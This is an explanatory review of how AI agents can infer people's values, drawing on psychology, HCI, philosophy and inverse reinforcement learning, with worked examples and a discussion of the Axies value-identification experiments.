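# Inferring human values for AI agents: evidence, methods and the disciplines they need

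## What it means to infer a person's values

Value inference means finding out which values matter to a person, and how that person ranks them, from what they do, what they write and how they answer questions. Most interest in it comes from research on AI agents, meaning software that recommends, chooses or acts for somebody. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls it a prerequisite for systems that follow the priorities of the people they affect. Psychologists, designers and philosophers also study values, but they disagree with computer scientists, and sometimes with one another, about what a value is.

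*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a household that installs solar panels to show how little a choice reveals by itself. The owners may have cared about sustainability, saving money, both, or neither. For example, they may have simply wanted to keep the lights on during power cuts. If the boiler then fails and the household asks an AI agent what to buy, the agent should base its advice on why the family bought the panels, not just on the fact that it did. A heat pump would suit a family that bought them for the sake of the climate, while a family that wanted lower bills might do better with a cheap gas boiler.

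### Values, preferences, norms and reward functions

A value is an abstract aim or standard that a person treats as a reason for choosing and judging across many situations. Sustainability is a value because it bears on the panels, the boiler, the car and a vote on a wind farm. A preference is a ranking of particular options. For example, this family would rather have panels than a bare roof. Several values could explain that preference, which makes it hard to infer values from preferences. A person's value priorities are the order or weight they give to a set of values in some context. Many papers call these a "value system" or, confusingly, "value preferences".

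A norm is a rule or expectation about conduct, such as an understanding on one street that nobody puts panels on the front of the roof. A household can obey it without sharing the value behind it. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, treat values and norms as separate things for an agent to estimate. They simulated a person playing the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. An even split could come from caring about fairness or from following a custom of even splits, and they warn that estimating values and norms from behaviour alone is not straightforward.

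The last term comes from computing. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, and it represents what an agent is after. In the simplest version one number covers everything. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep the values apart instead. Each value has its own reward function, and a person's priorities are weights that add up to 1. With two values, the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

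R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a).

In an invented example of the solar case, household A gives sustainability a weight of 0.7 and saving money a weight of 0.3, while household B gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Option | Sustainability | Saving money | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Bare roof | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Heat pump | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
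| Gas boiler | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Both households prefer the panels, as would a household with any other weights, because on these scores the panels score higher than the bare roof on both values. We therefore can't infer anything about a household's weights from this purchase. The two households disagree only about heating, where a household prefers the heat pump if its weight on sustainability is above about 0.42 and the boiler if it is below.

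The two middle columns rest on an assumption about what "sustainable" means when applied to a roof. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call this meaning the grounding of a value. They assume that people in one society nearly agree on it and differ mainly in how much weight they give each value, and they cite medicine as a field where that holds. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with that assumption. One person defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community, another opposes it because pollution harms the community, and both argue from the same value. Likewise, a neighbour who objects to the mining behind solar panels might rank sustainability first and still leave the roof bare, and an agent that took the meaning for granted would wrongly infer that the neighbour was indifferent to sustainability.

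### Why a developer cannot simply write the values in

Liscio (2024), in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, gives two reasons to infer people's values rather than give an agent a fixed ranking. A fixed ranking would probably reflect the priorities of a small and powerful group. It also could not follow people's priorities as they change with context. For example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Tzeng and Dignum add that people cannot foresee every scenario an agent will meet, and that a society's priorities shift over the years, as when concern about the environment grows.

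There is also an older worry about safety. Liscio recalls King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an extremely capable machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the planet's resources doing so. In both stories, someone states a wish but leaves out the conditions that everyone takes for granted. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) concludes that a machine should start out uncertain about human values and learn them from behaviour, because this substantially reduces the risk from a badly specified goal.

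Developers who infer values still have to make value-laden decisions, however. They have to choose the list of values and decide that a weighted sum fairly represents how people trade one value against another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make both decisions at the outset. A weighted sum is a poor fit for a family that would not give up its privacy for any saving. The developer's judgement now shapes the method instead of the ranking, and users are probably less likely to notice it there.

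### Four accounts of what a value is

Computer scientists and economists usually represent a person's values as a utility function, which is closely related to a reward function. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes the usual way to infer one. The researcher assumes that people choose almost optimally according to some utility function, with only random errors, and infers the function from their choices. This approach is explicit and makes testable predictions, but the function only has to fit the choices and need not match anything the person would recognise as a reason.

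Psychologists start from motivation. *Understanding values* (2022) sets out the main features of Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, the one AI researchers borrow most often. In this theory, values are beliefs tied to feelings. They refer to desirable goals, apply across particular actions and situations, and serve as standards for judging people and policies. Each person also ranks their values, and the trade-off among those relevant to a situation guides what the person does. Schwartz identifies ten broad values, including security, hedonism, achievement and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle according to which ones tend to conflict. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) attributes to most social scientists the broadly similar view that values are deep, abstract motivations behind attitudes and actions.

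Schwartz writes that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. The solar household may never have faced such a conflict. If the owners expected the panels to lower both their bills and their emissions, they didn't have to decide which they cared about more, and they might not be able to tell an agent that asked.

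Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), who study how people use technology, tend to look for values in lived experience. A designer can do little with a word picked from a list until it is tied to a specific situation, such as using a particular thermostat at home. Value Sensitive Design, a family of methods, tries to draw out the values of the people whom a technology will affect. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues mention researchers who showed participants relevant photographs to tie the conversation to a setting. They also cite Tuomela and colleagues, who used sensory ethnography, fieldwork that attends to what people see, hear and feel in a place, to study people living with a smart home energy system. The same method would suit a study of the solar household.

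HCI researchers disagree about what it means to infer a person's values. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* criticizes design methods that treat values as inner mental preferences which a researcher can identify by asking. It uses discursive psychology, the study of how people use talk to get things done, to examine what designers are doing when they answer interview questions about values. If this approach is right, an answer such as "we did it for the planet" partly serves a purpose in the conversation with the interviewer, and an agent should not copy it straight into a profile of the speaker's values.

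Philosophers disagree about whether valuing something is just a way of desiring it. Samuel Scheffler thinks it is more than that, as Liscio and colleagues report in their 2024 paper. One can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting them for oneself. On his account, someone who values a thing is disposed, among other things, to treat considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. Someone who values privacy will weigh how a proposed action affects their privacy whenever it is at stake. A household that values sustainability may still buy a gas boiler, but it will consider the emissions when deciding. Liscio and colleagues use this claim as a premise for estimating people's priorities from the reasons they state. They place this work within descriptive ethics, which studies what people value and leaves open what they ought to value.

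Philosophers also separate what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses this distinction to argue that an observer can infer one value from another, much as one infers a value from an action. Almost nobody's actions have shown how they feel about an unprecedented catastrophe, yet anyone can predict that people would want to avoid one, because it would wreck so much else they care about. Similarly, an agent that knew the solar family was saving for a daughter's education could guess how the family felt about many purchases it had never made. The inference depends on people valuing the means to their ends, and they don't always act as if they do.

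Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An agent that does this person's shopping would have to decide whether to restock the cigarettes.

An AI agent that models a smoker with a simple utility function would infer from thousands of cigarette purchases that the smoker values cigarettes highly, and would restock them. Evans and colleagues point out that such a model may predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. They keep the utility approach but add a human tendency to give too much weight to the near future, so that the model can treat a purchase as giving in to temptation. The same shopping history can then support the conclusion that the smoker does not value cigarettes highly.

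On Schwartz's account, the smoker has at least two real goals that conflict: pleasure and protecting their own health. Daily smoking is evidence that they put pleasure first, but it comes from only one area of life, and values hold across situations. A psychologist would want to know whether the same person exercises, wears a seat belt and goes to the dentist. If so, tobacco may be an exception in someone who otherwise ranks health high, and the agent should not decide which value comes first from the shopping history alone.

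An HCI researcher would want to see how the cigarette fits into the smoker's day. It may be part of a ten-minute break outside with a friend from another department, in which case the smoker values the company. Neither restocking the cigarettes nor withholding them would address that.

For Scheffler, it matters what the smoker counts as a reason. Health clearly counts, since the smoker thinks about it and wants to quit because of it, but the craving need not count as valuing at all. This favours leaving the cigarettes off the list, or at least asking the smoker. However, it depends on the smoker actually deliberating, and Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's rival view that moral choices rest more on intuition than on reasoning. They do not try to refute his view, but limit their own claim to settings such as public consultations, where people are meant to deliberate.

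### Sotala's argument against preference

Kaj Sotala thinks much of the trouble lies in the notion of preference. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) begins with the standard definition, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: given any two options, a person prefers one, prefers the other, or ranks them equally. A preference is then in effect a function that takes in the state of the person and the state of the world and returns a choice. Economists find this convenient because they can model behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons, but Sotala argues that leaving out the reasons makes preference too thin a notion for machines that are supposed to learn values. The best-known complaint about utility functions is that people choose inconsistently, which he considers far from the most serious problem.

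Sotala is more concerned about inner conflict. A drug addict may desire the drug and also desire not to desire it, and a simple ranking of options does not represent the second desire well. Sotala also describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one with two treats and one with five, and receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule, so their choices are recorded as a preference for fewer treats. Sotala presumes that the children would object to that description, which is plausible, although the researchers did not report how the children reacted.

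He next cites a finding from neuroscience that wanting something and liking it depend on distinct neural processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Intuitively, he says, behaviour that a person both wants and likes should matter more than behaviour the person only wants, but a record of choices cannot separate the two. A black box also contains no account of how a person's values might change.

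Sotala's most telling example concerns new situations. American law used to hold that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to any height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, so ownership now stopped at some height. Sotala suggests that this seemed right because it took very little from landowners and made air travel possible. To reach that judgement, one has to know why people cared about owning the space above their land. The solar household poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Knowing that the owners wanted to reduce emissions, or to get through power cuts, would help us predict whether they would like a home battery or a share in a neighbourhood grid, which we can't tell from their preference for panels over a bare roof.

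The argument is very effective against a model that records only choices. It is less effective against Evans and colleagues, who model the temptation and false beliefs behind a choice, or against Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who give each value its own reward function. Some of it still applies to Evans and colleagues, because they infer a fixed utility function, so a smoker whose values are changing remains a problem for them.

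Sotala's case against preference is stronger than the theory he offers in its place. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, a reward is an immediate signal and the value of a state is the reward expected from there onwards. He proposes that human values are concepts covering situations in which a person has received rewards before. These concepts have become associated with good or bad feelings, and the person comes to value them for their own sake. He admits that the proposal is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, as the smoker does.

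### Three steps, and the evidence for them

An agent can make progress before researchers in the four disciplines agree. Liscio and colleagues (2023) divide value inference into three steps. Identification finds the values relevant to a decision. Estimation works out how each person ranks them. Aggregation combines many people's rankings into one for the group, or into several if their views form distinct clusters.

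A council designing a subsidy for solar panels would first have to identify what matters to residents, such as sustainability, cost and perhaps the look of the old town. It would then estimate each household's priorities and combine them into something a policy can follow. An agent that advises a single family on its heating can stop after estimation. In both cases, mistakes in one step affect the later ones. If the list contains only sustainability and cost, a family that bought panels to be independent of the grid will be given a ranking of two values that did not motivate it. This is one reason the framework includes a loop that lets people correct earlier steps.

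Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. Liscio's 2024 thesis adds a classification step between identification and estimation, which detects the values behind the reasons people write down. It treats aggregation as coming after value inference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that the three-step scheme omits value learning, by which they mean working out how well a particular decision serves a given value. The objection seems fair, because it concerns the two middle columns of the solar table, and the weights can't be applied without them.

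Researchers gather evidence in broadly three ways: they observe what people do, they collect questionnaire answers and written text, or they interact with people directly. Estimation can draw on all three for the same person. For the solar household, an agent might have the purchase and the meter readings, a comment that one of the owners left on a council consultation, and the reply to a question it asked. But actions alone don't establish a person's motive. Direct questions about values, according to Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, often bring incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not reflect real behaviour. The guided conversations that HCI researchers run need human moderators, which limits how many people they can reach.

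One source of evidence can sometimes easily settle what another leaves open. With the invented scores, the agent could learn nothing about the household's weights from the solar purchase. A written remark about high bills would suggest that money matters to the family, but not how much. If the agent asked whether the family would rather have the heat pump or the boiler, and the answer was sincere, it would learn which side of the 0.42 threshold the family is on.

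## Finding which values matter in a setting

The 0.42 threshold is meaningful only if sustainability and saving money are the values at stake in the choice of heating. Suppose the family prefers the heat pump because one of the parents is afraid of gas leaks, and safety is not on the agent's list of values. The agent will attribute the choice to sustainability, and may then recommend an expensive green electricity tariff that nobody in the house wants. Further answers might show that the two values fit the family's choices badly, but the agent could not identify safety as the missing value, because its model does not include it.

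The values researchers identify limit every later step. Researchers either borrow a general list meant to apply to everyone or draw up one for the decision at hand.

### General lists

Psychologists don't agree on how many values there are. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) compares six well-known models, which range from Geert Hofstede's four cultural dimensions to the 58 items that Schwartz groups under his ten basic values. Researchers have tested Schwartz's model in 82 countries. According to Tzeng and Dignum, he developed it by combining theory with a statistical analysis of how people in different cultures rated the importance of each value. The model also arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours such as self-direction and stimulation tend to go together, while self-direction and tradition conflict, so an agent that knows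 one of a person's priorities has some evidence about the others.

Moral Foundations Theory offers a shorter list. Jesse Graham and colleagues proposed that morality rests on five innate foundations, each running from a virtue to a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. They compare the foundations to taste receptors, which combine to produce everything we taste. Liscio reports that differences in how people rank the foundations help explain the divide between liberals and conservatives in the United States. But the theory covers only morality, so it has no obvious place for the family's wish to save money.

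Researchers can use a general list of values to compare groups, which they could not do if each group had its own list. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used Schwartz's ten values as a common scale for people and language models. It marked each question in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, as counting for or against one or more of the values, then turned each set of answers into ten scores.

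General lists also remind developers of values they would otherwise overlook. Shahin and colleagues summarize a review by Harsha Perera and colleagues, which found that only 216 of 1,350 papers from leading software engineering venues were directly relevant to human values. Security and privacy received attention, but curiosity, pleasure and social justice received very little.

Researchers can narrow a general list of values to those that matter in a particular project. *Identifying human values from goal models* (Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues, 2023) does this for Pharaon, a European project on technology for older adults. The project's partners had already recorded what users wanted in diagrams that included emotional goals, such as an older adult feeling empowered or a caregiver feeling informed. Five analysts, including a social scientist who knew Schwartz's theory of values well, matched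 these goals to the theory's ten values and settled disagreements in workshops. They found nine of the ten, and security and self-direction together made up almost 45% of the values they identified. Designers can use this result to decide where to concentrate. But the analysts could only propose values from Schwartz's theory, so they could not discover any that it lacks.

The main objection to general lists of values is that they are too broad to guide a decision. Tzeng and Dignum consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point but say its values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour. Liscio imagines a consultation on green energy. Officials could ask residents to choose between security and self-direction, or between preserving the landscape and making the region energy-independent. He conjectures that residents would find the second question easier to answer and that officials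 would learn more from the answer.

### Value Sensitive Design

Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman introduced in the 1990s, combines three kinds of investigation, and designers go back and forth between them. In a conceptual investigation, they ask which values a technology should support, and whose. For a smart thermostat, they would need to consider people such as a lodger who feels the cold but has no access to the app. In an empirical investigation, they study how people understand and rank those values in their own homes. In a technical investigation, they examine how the device's features help or hinder those values. A thermostat that records when each room is occupied might save energy but reduce the lodger's privacy.

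The method's founders also recommended a list of 12 values, including human welfare, ownership, autonomy and privacy. Critics questioned whether designers had any basis for proclaiming such values in changing social contexts, and saw a bias towards Western, liberal and civic ideals. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (Liao and Muller, 2019) describes this criticism and the methods that followed for drawing values from interviews and card exercises. Researchers still use preset lists. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the hidden instructions that steer chatbots, participants chose up to five values per topic from a list of 13 and explained their choices. The explanations could point to a value missing from the list, but only if the researchers looked for one.

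Liao and Muller asked participants to complete a story instead of using a list. In the story, a couple must return to work after parental leave and go to an online shop to order a robot nanny. The story breaks off as they start to change specifications copied from their friends. The shop is a familiar setting, and picking features forces people to say what they care about in a nanny.

Six volunteers were interviewed or did writing tasks, and a group at a design workshop listed features the shop should offer. Interviews drew out people's reasons better, including which values came first. Volunteers who wrote were more willing to explore what happened after the purchase. The researchers then grouped the material into themes by hand. Some of the values they found were already on Friedman's list, such as accountability, trust and identity. Others were specific to childcare: keeping up a family's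 traditions, including its language and habits, and the child's social development. Participants disagreed widely about how much autonomy and privacy the robot should have.

In another story, the owner of an apple orchard had to choose between robots and migrant workers. Participants refused the choice and suggested alternatives, such as employing people for the most expensive varieties and robots for the rest. A questionnaire offering only the two options would have recorded a preference these participants did not hold.

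The results are promising but come from very few people, and Liao and Muller call them preliminary. The study would also be hard to enlarge, since somebody has to run every interview and read every story. Of the 51 approaches to building values into software that Shahin and colleagues reviewed, only 14 had tools that were at least partly automated. One way to reach more people is to collect what they have already written. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) applies Value Sensitive Design to online discussions about using chatbots for mental health. Researchers can draw on far more people this way than in a workshop, but they can't ask them what they meant.

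### How Axies builds a list from people's opinions

Liscio and his colleagues designed Axies to keep human judgement while covering a large body of text. It starts from a collection of opinions about one decision. A small group of annotators reads a sample of them and lists values, giving each a name, some keywords and a defining goal, which is what a person who holds the value wants in that setting.

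In the first phase, exploration, each annotator works alone. Software converts every opinion into a string of 768 numbers, in such a way that opinions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same for each value that an annotator adds, using the value's name and keywords. It can then calculate how far any unread opinion *o* is from what the annotators have covered:

d(o) = the smallest distance between *o* and any opinion already shown to the group, or any value already on this annotator's list.

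The annotator next sees the opinion with the largest d(o). If the group has already read many opinions about loneliness in nursing homes, the software will skip further remarks on it and might show one about bankrupt restaurants. The annotator considers which value lies behind the opinion, then adds that value to the list, changes an existing entry or moves on. An annotator who is unsure about a value can also call up the opinions closest to it. Exploration ends when new opinions no longer change the list.

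In the second phase, consolidation, the group merges its lists. The software presents the two most similar values first, and whoever proposed each one explains it, going back to the opinions that prompted it if necessary. The group then merges the pair, rewords it or leaves it unchanged. Finally, the annotators write the defining goals and check every entry against Schwartz's account of what a value is, leaving out the requirement that values apply across situations.

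### What the experiments found

Liscio and his colleagues tested Axies on two Dutch surveys from the spring of 2020. In one, people across the country said which pandemic restrictions the government should lift first. In the other, residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a northern municipality, answered questions about future energy policy. Participants chose among policy options and could add reasons, which gave the researchers 59,461 opinions on the pandemic and 3,221 on energy.

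Six researchers acted as annotators in two groups of three, and each group made a list of values for each setting. An exploration took a little over an hour on average, and each consolidation took just under two hours. Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy then judged how useful each value would be to a policy maker. Finally, 72 online workers rated how clear the values were and used the lists to label 100 opinions from each survey.

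| List | Values before and after consolidation | Mean clarity (1 to 5) | Labels given to 100 opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, group 1 | 35, then 11 | 4.47 | 238 |
| Pandemic, group 2 | 32, then 9 | 4.34 | 172 |
| Energy, group 1 | 40, then 14 | 3.95 | 149 |
| Energy, group 2 | 37, then 13 | 4.29 | 183 |
| Schwartz | 10 | 4.58 | 113 (pandemic), 90 (energy) |

The policy raters clearly preferred the lists made for the setting. The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is 1 if every value on one list scores above every value on the other and 0 if neither list has the advantage. Against Schwartz's values, the pandemic lists scored 0.66 on the pandemic and the energy lists scored 0.92 on energy. The lists lost this advantage in the other setting. On energy policy, the pandemic lists did practically no better than Schwartz's, so a developer who reuses a specific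 list elsewhere may gain nothing over a general one.

Only two people gave these ratings, and one result is odd. Group 1's pandemic list included "control", defined as having and respecting rules that stop the disease from spreading. The raters scored it below 3 out of 5 for pandemic policy and above 3 for energy policy. They may have been responding to the name rather than the definition.

Online workers found Schwartz's values slightly clearer than the specific ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for energy. The least clear entry was "distrust", which stood for the view that government and large companies should not solve problems for citizens. That is arguably an opinion about who should act, based on a value such as independence.

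The researchers checked whether the two groups' lists were consistent by comparing the opinions that workers had labelled with each value. Every value on one group's list shared at least some opinions with a value on the other's. For example, "economic prosperity" on one list corresponded to "economic security" on the other, and "fairness" was spread over "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". This is a weak test because a single shared opinion is enough to pass it, and Liscio accepts that the finding needs a better one.

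Workers also agreed with one another more often when they used the specific lists. Fleiss' kappa measures this agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. "Economic security" and "landscape preservation" both reached 0.63, while the best result for any of Schwartz's values was 0.23. But the specific lists also contain abstract values, and workers barely agreed on those, with kappas of 0.14 for fairness in the pandemic, 0.03 for sustainability, and close to zero for autonomy on both pandemic lists. A reader can recognize the high-scoring values from the topic of a remark. Two people can easily agree that a remark is about the landscape without agreeing on why its author cares about it, so some of the advantage probably comes from labelling topics, which is easier than labelling values.

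The experiments also do not reveal how much the software contributed, because no group made a list without it.

### Language models that draft the list

Axies shows annotators a sample because nobody can read 59,461 opinions. Current language models can process all of them, and some researchers have given models the annotators' job. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) uses models to pick out short value-laden expressions from a body of text, name the values behind them and filter the results into a list. Language models also wrote the text, because the researchers wanted to know which values models endorse. The same procedure could run on responses to a public consultation. The paper reports a check that the generated values are comprehensive, but if the list were meant to describe residents' values, residents would also need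 to say whether they recognize it.

Other projects involve people more directly. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), a proposal for the early stages of software design, has participants play a role-playing game and uses a language model to interpret the moral outlook that emerges. It stresses that such an analysis needs openly stated prompts, an explicit framework and a procedure for validating the results. *AI and My Values* (2026) offers one such procedure, though it studies individuals rather than value lists. A model infers people's values from their casual conversations, and those people then critique the result in interviews. The study also compares the model's answers to a set of questions with people's own answers, and tests the model on questions about things they hadn't discussed. An equivalent test for a value list would be to give people a new policy proposal and see whether they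 raise concerns that the list doesn't cover.

Liscio argues that people should keep the final say over which values are relevant, but a model could still do most of the reading. The annotators would then spend their time questioning the draft, and a council could invite many more than six people to do this.

### Both kinds of list in one consultation

Suppose Súdwest-Fryslân is considering a row of wind turbines. The municipality had met public resistance to earlier sustainable energy projects, and it ran its survey partly to avoid a repeat. One resident supports the turbines because of climate change. Another opposes them because they would spoil the view over the fields. Schwartz's scheme puts both protecting the environment and "a world of beauty" under universalism, so the two residents could receive the same high score on that value, and the council would not see the conflict it has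 to resolve. Group 1's energy list separates the two concerns, with the first resident's under "sustainability" and the second's under "landscape preservation".

In the pandemic setting, too, Schwartz's "security" covers both personal health and the stability of society, whereas group 2 separated "safety and health" from "economic security", a distinction behind many arguments about lockdowns. Still, the policy raters found Schwartz's values more useful for the pandemic than for energy. Liscio attributes this to the pandemic affecting most areas of life, which made more of the ten values relevant. A general list is therefore a better substitute for a setting-specific one when a decision affects many areas of life.

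The general list could also help the council in Súdwest-Fryslân check for values the energy lists may have missed. Two of Schwartz's ten values, tradition and stimulation, had almost no counterpart on either energy list. Tradition may have no bearing on energy in the region, or the survey's policy options may have given nobody a reason to mention it. The council could ask residents directly about the values without a counterpart. It could also record which general value each specific one belongs to, so that it can still make some comparisons between its residents and those of other municipalities.

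For a decision like this one, the specific list should come first, because a list that merges the two sides of a dispute can't help settle it. The general list is more useful afterwards, as a check for gaps.

### Who is missing from the list

A resident's concern could reach the energy list only if the resident took part in the survey and wrote down a reason, which was optional. Software translated the Dutch into English because some annotators did not read Dutch fluently. The remark then had to be among those the annotators saw, and three researchers had to agree on what to call it. All six annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35. Liscio acknowledges that nobody knows how a more varied group would have changed the lists.

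The wording of the pandemic lists suggests that the annotators' own views could matter. One group named a value "acceptance of misbehavior". People who thought it reasonable to bend the rules after weeks of isolation would probably not have described their view that way. The other group's keywords for autonomy included "individualist" and "self-concern" alongside "choice" and "liberty". An agent that used these entries would start with the annotators' opinion of the people it was meant to represent.

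In the experiments, online workers could label an opinion with a value from the list or mark it as containing no value, but they could not report that a value was missing. Most of the workers lived in Europe. The researchers did not recruit them from the survey participants who had written the opinions, so nobody asked those participants whether the finished lists expressed what they had meant.

Some affected people are left out from the start. Liscio points out that the pandemic list reflects residents in general and may not suit healthcare workers. Value Sensitive Design requires designers to look for people who are affected by a technology but don't use it, though designers can identify these people without consulting them. In the robot nanny story, the adults spoke for the baby, and Liao and Muller do not mention asking any working nannies.

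Liscio sketches a remedy with an imaginary citizen called Amber, who takes part in an online debate about pandemic rules. Her agent shows her the values it has inferred and asks whether they are right. If she says the list leaves out something she cares about, the agent goes back to value identification and can change the list itself, rather than only adjusting the weights of the values already on it.

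## Inferring values from observed actions

Once Amber and her agent agree on a list of values, the agent still has to work out how much weight she gives each one, and one way is to watch what she does. Actions usually take money, time or effort, so they can reveal priorities that people would hide when answering politely, and an agent can often record them without interrupting anyone. But several values can explain one purchase, as with the solar panels, so the agent also needs a theory of how people choose.

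### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed revealed preference, a theory that infers what people prefer from what they buy. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, which they could not measure directly, and Samuelson wanted to start from the purchases instead. Suppose a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods, *a* and *b*, and buys *a*. The shopper has revealed a preference for *a* over *b*. The theory also requires consistency, so the shopper should not buy *b* on another day when *a* is affordable. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases passes a test of this kind, the shopper could have been maximizing some utility function.

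The theory assumes that the observer knows what the shopper turned down. Someone who buys an orange may have chosen it over an apple, or over the bus fare home. The theory also assumes that tastes stay the same from one purchase to the next, although people can rationally change their minds. Even when both assumptions hold, the result is only a ranking of baskets. To get from the ranking to values, someone has to describe what each basket is good for.

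Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same idea to people who take many actions in a row. The programmer supplies a record of behaviour and the machine searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. It also needs information about which situations a person can be in, which actions are available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. Those probabilities matter because people often act for a later benefit. A firefighter who stops to prepare equipment rescues nobody in that minute, so an agent that ignored what the equipment makes possible might infer that the firefighter cares little about the people inside.

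Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They assumed an expert who always acts optimally and showed that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how later researchers added conditions for choosing among these functions. In 2004, for example, Pieter Abbeel and Ng tried to match the learned behaviour to the expert's on a set of measured features. Others used measures of entropy, which lead to a model where people usually, but not always, choose the better option.

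### A choice model that allows for mistakes

The model gives the probability that a person picks an option *a*:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(a))

Here φ(a) is a list of numbers showing how far the option serves each value. The list *w* gives the person's weights in the same order. The product w·φ(a) is the option's weighted total, calculated as in the solar table. The number β, which is zero or more, represents how reliably the person picks the better option. The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one and grows quickly. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for every option, then divide each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

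Suppose the solar household replaces its fridge, washing machine and dryer over a few years. Each time it chooses between an efficient but expensive model, A, and a cheap ordinary one, B. A scores (1, 0) on sustainability and savings, and B scores (0, 1). The agent considers two candidates for the household's weights, (2, 1) and (1, 2), assigns them equal prior probability, and sets β to 1.

If the weights are (2, 1), A totals 2 and B totals 1. The probability of choosing A is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73, and that of choosing B is about 0.27. If the weights are (1, 2), these probabilities swap. The household buys the efficient fridge, the efficient washing machine and the cheap dryer. The first candidate gives this sequence a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.144, and the second gives it 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.053. Since both candidates were equally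 likely at the start, the first now has a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053), or about 0.73.

| Choices so far | Probability of (2, 1) | Probability of (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A, A | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| A, A, B | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The cheap dryer offsets the evidence from one of the efficient appliances, so the agent ends up as confident as it was after the fridge. If the three choices were alike, revealed preference would imply that the household was either indifferent or inconsistent. Under the noisy model, the dryer can be an ordinary lapse, and the agent can still learn from the other two purchases.

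How much the agent learns depends heavily on β. With β at 5, the same three purchases would give the first candidate a probability of 0.99, because a household that careful would hardly ever buy the wrong appliance. With β at 0.1, the probability would be 0.52, because the household would be choosing almost at random. An agent that misjudges how careful people are will therefore draw conclusions from their purchases that are too strong or too weak.

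The size of the weights matters for the same reason. Weights of (2, 1) rank the options in the same order as weights of (2/3, 1/3), which add up to 1 like those in the solar table. But the smaller weights produce the same probabilities only if β rises from 1 to 3.

An IRL program usually starts with arbitrary weights, calculates how often a person with those weights would take each action, compares those predictions with the record, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The household chose A two times out of three, so with β at 1 the program would stop once the weight on sustainability exceeded the weight on savings by about 0.69, where the model predicts A two-thirds of the time. When actions have later consequences, the program replaces the score of the option itself with the total reward the person can expect after choosing it. The score for preparing the equipment then includes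 the reward the firefighter can expect later.

### What serves a value, and how much weight it gets

The calculation took φ as given, but the choice of φ has a large effect on what an agent can learn. *Mammalian Value Systems* borrows an example from negotiation theory in which one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. The first friend likes spicy food and the second wants noodles, so Thai food would please them both. If φ scores each cuisine on spice and noodles, Indian gets (1, 0), Italian (0, 1) and Thai (1, 1). With weights of (2, 1) for the first friend and (1, 2) for the second, each friend's original choice totals 2, and Thai totals 3 for both. If φ listed only the names of the cuisines, the agent would have no reason to suggest Thai, however often it saw the friends eat Indian and Italian food.

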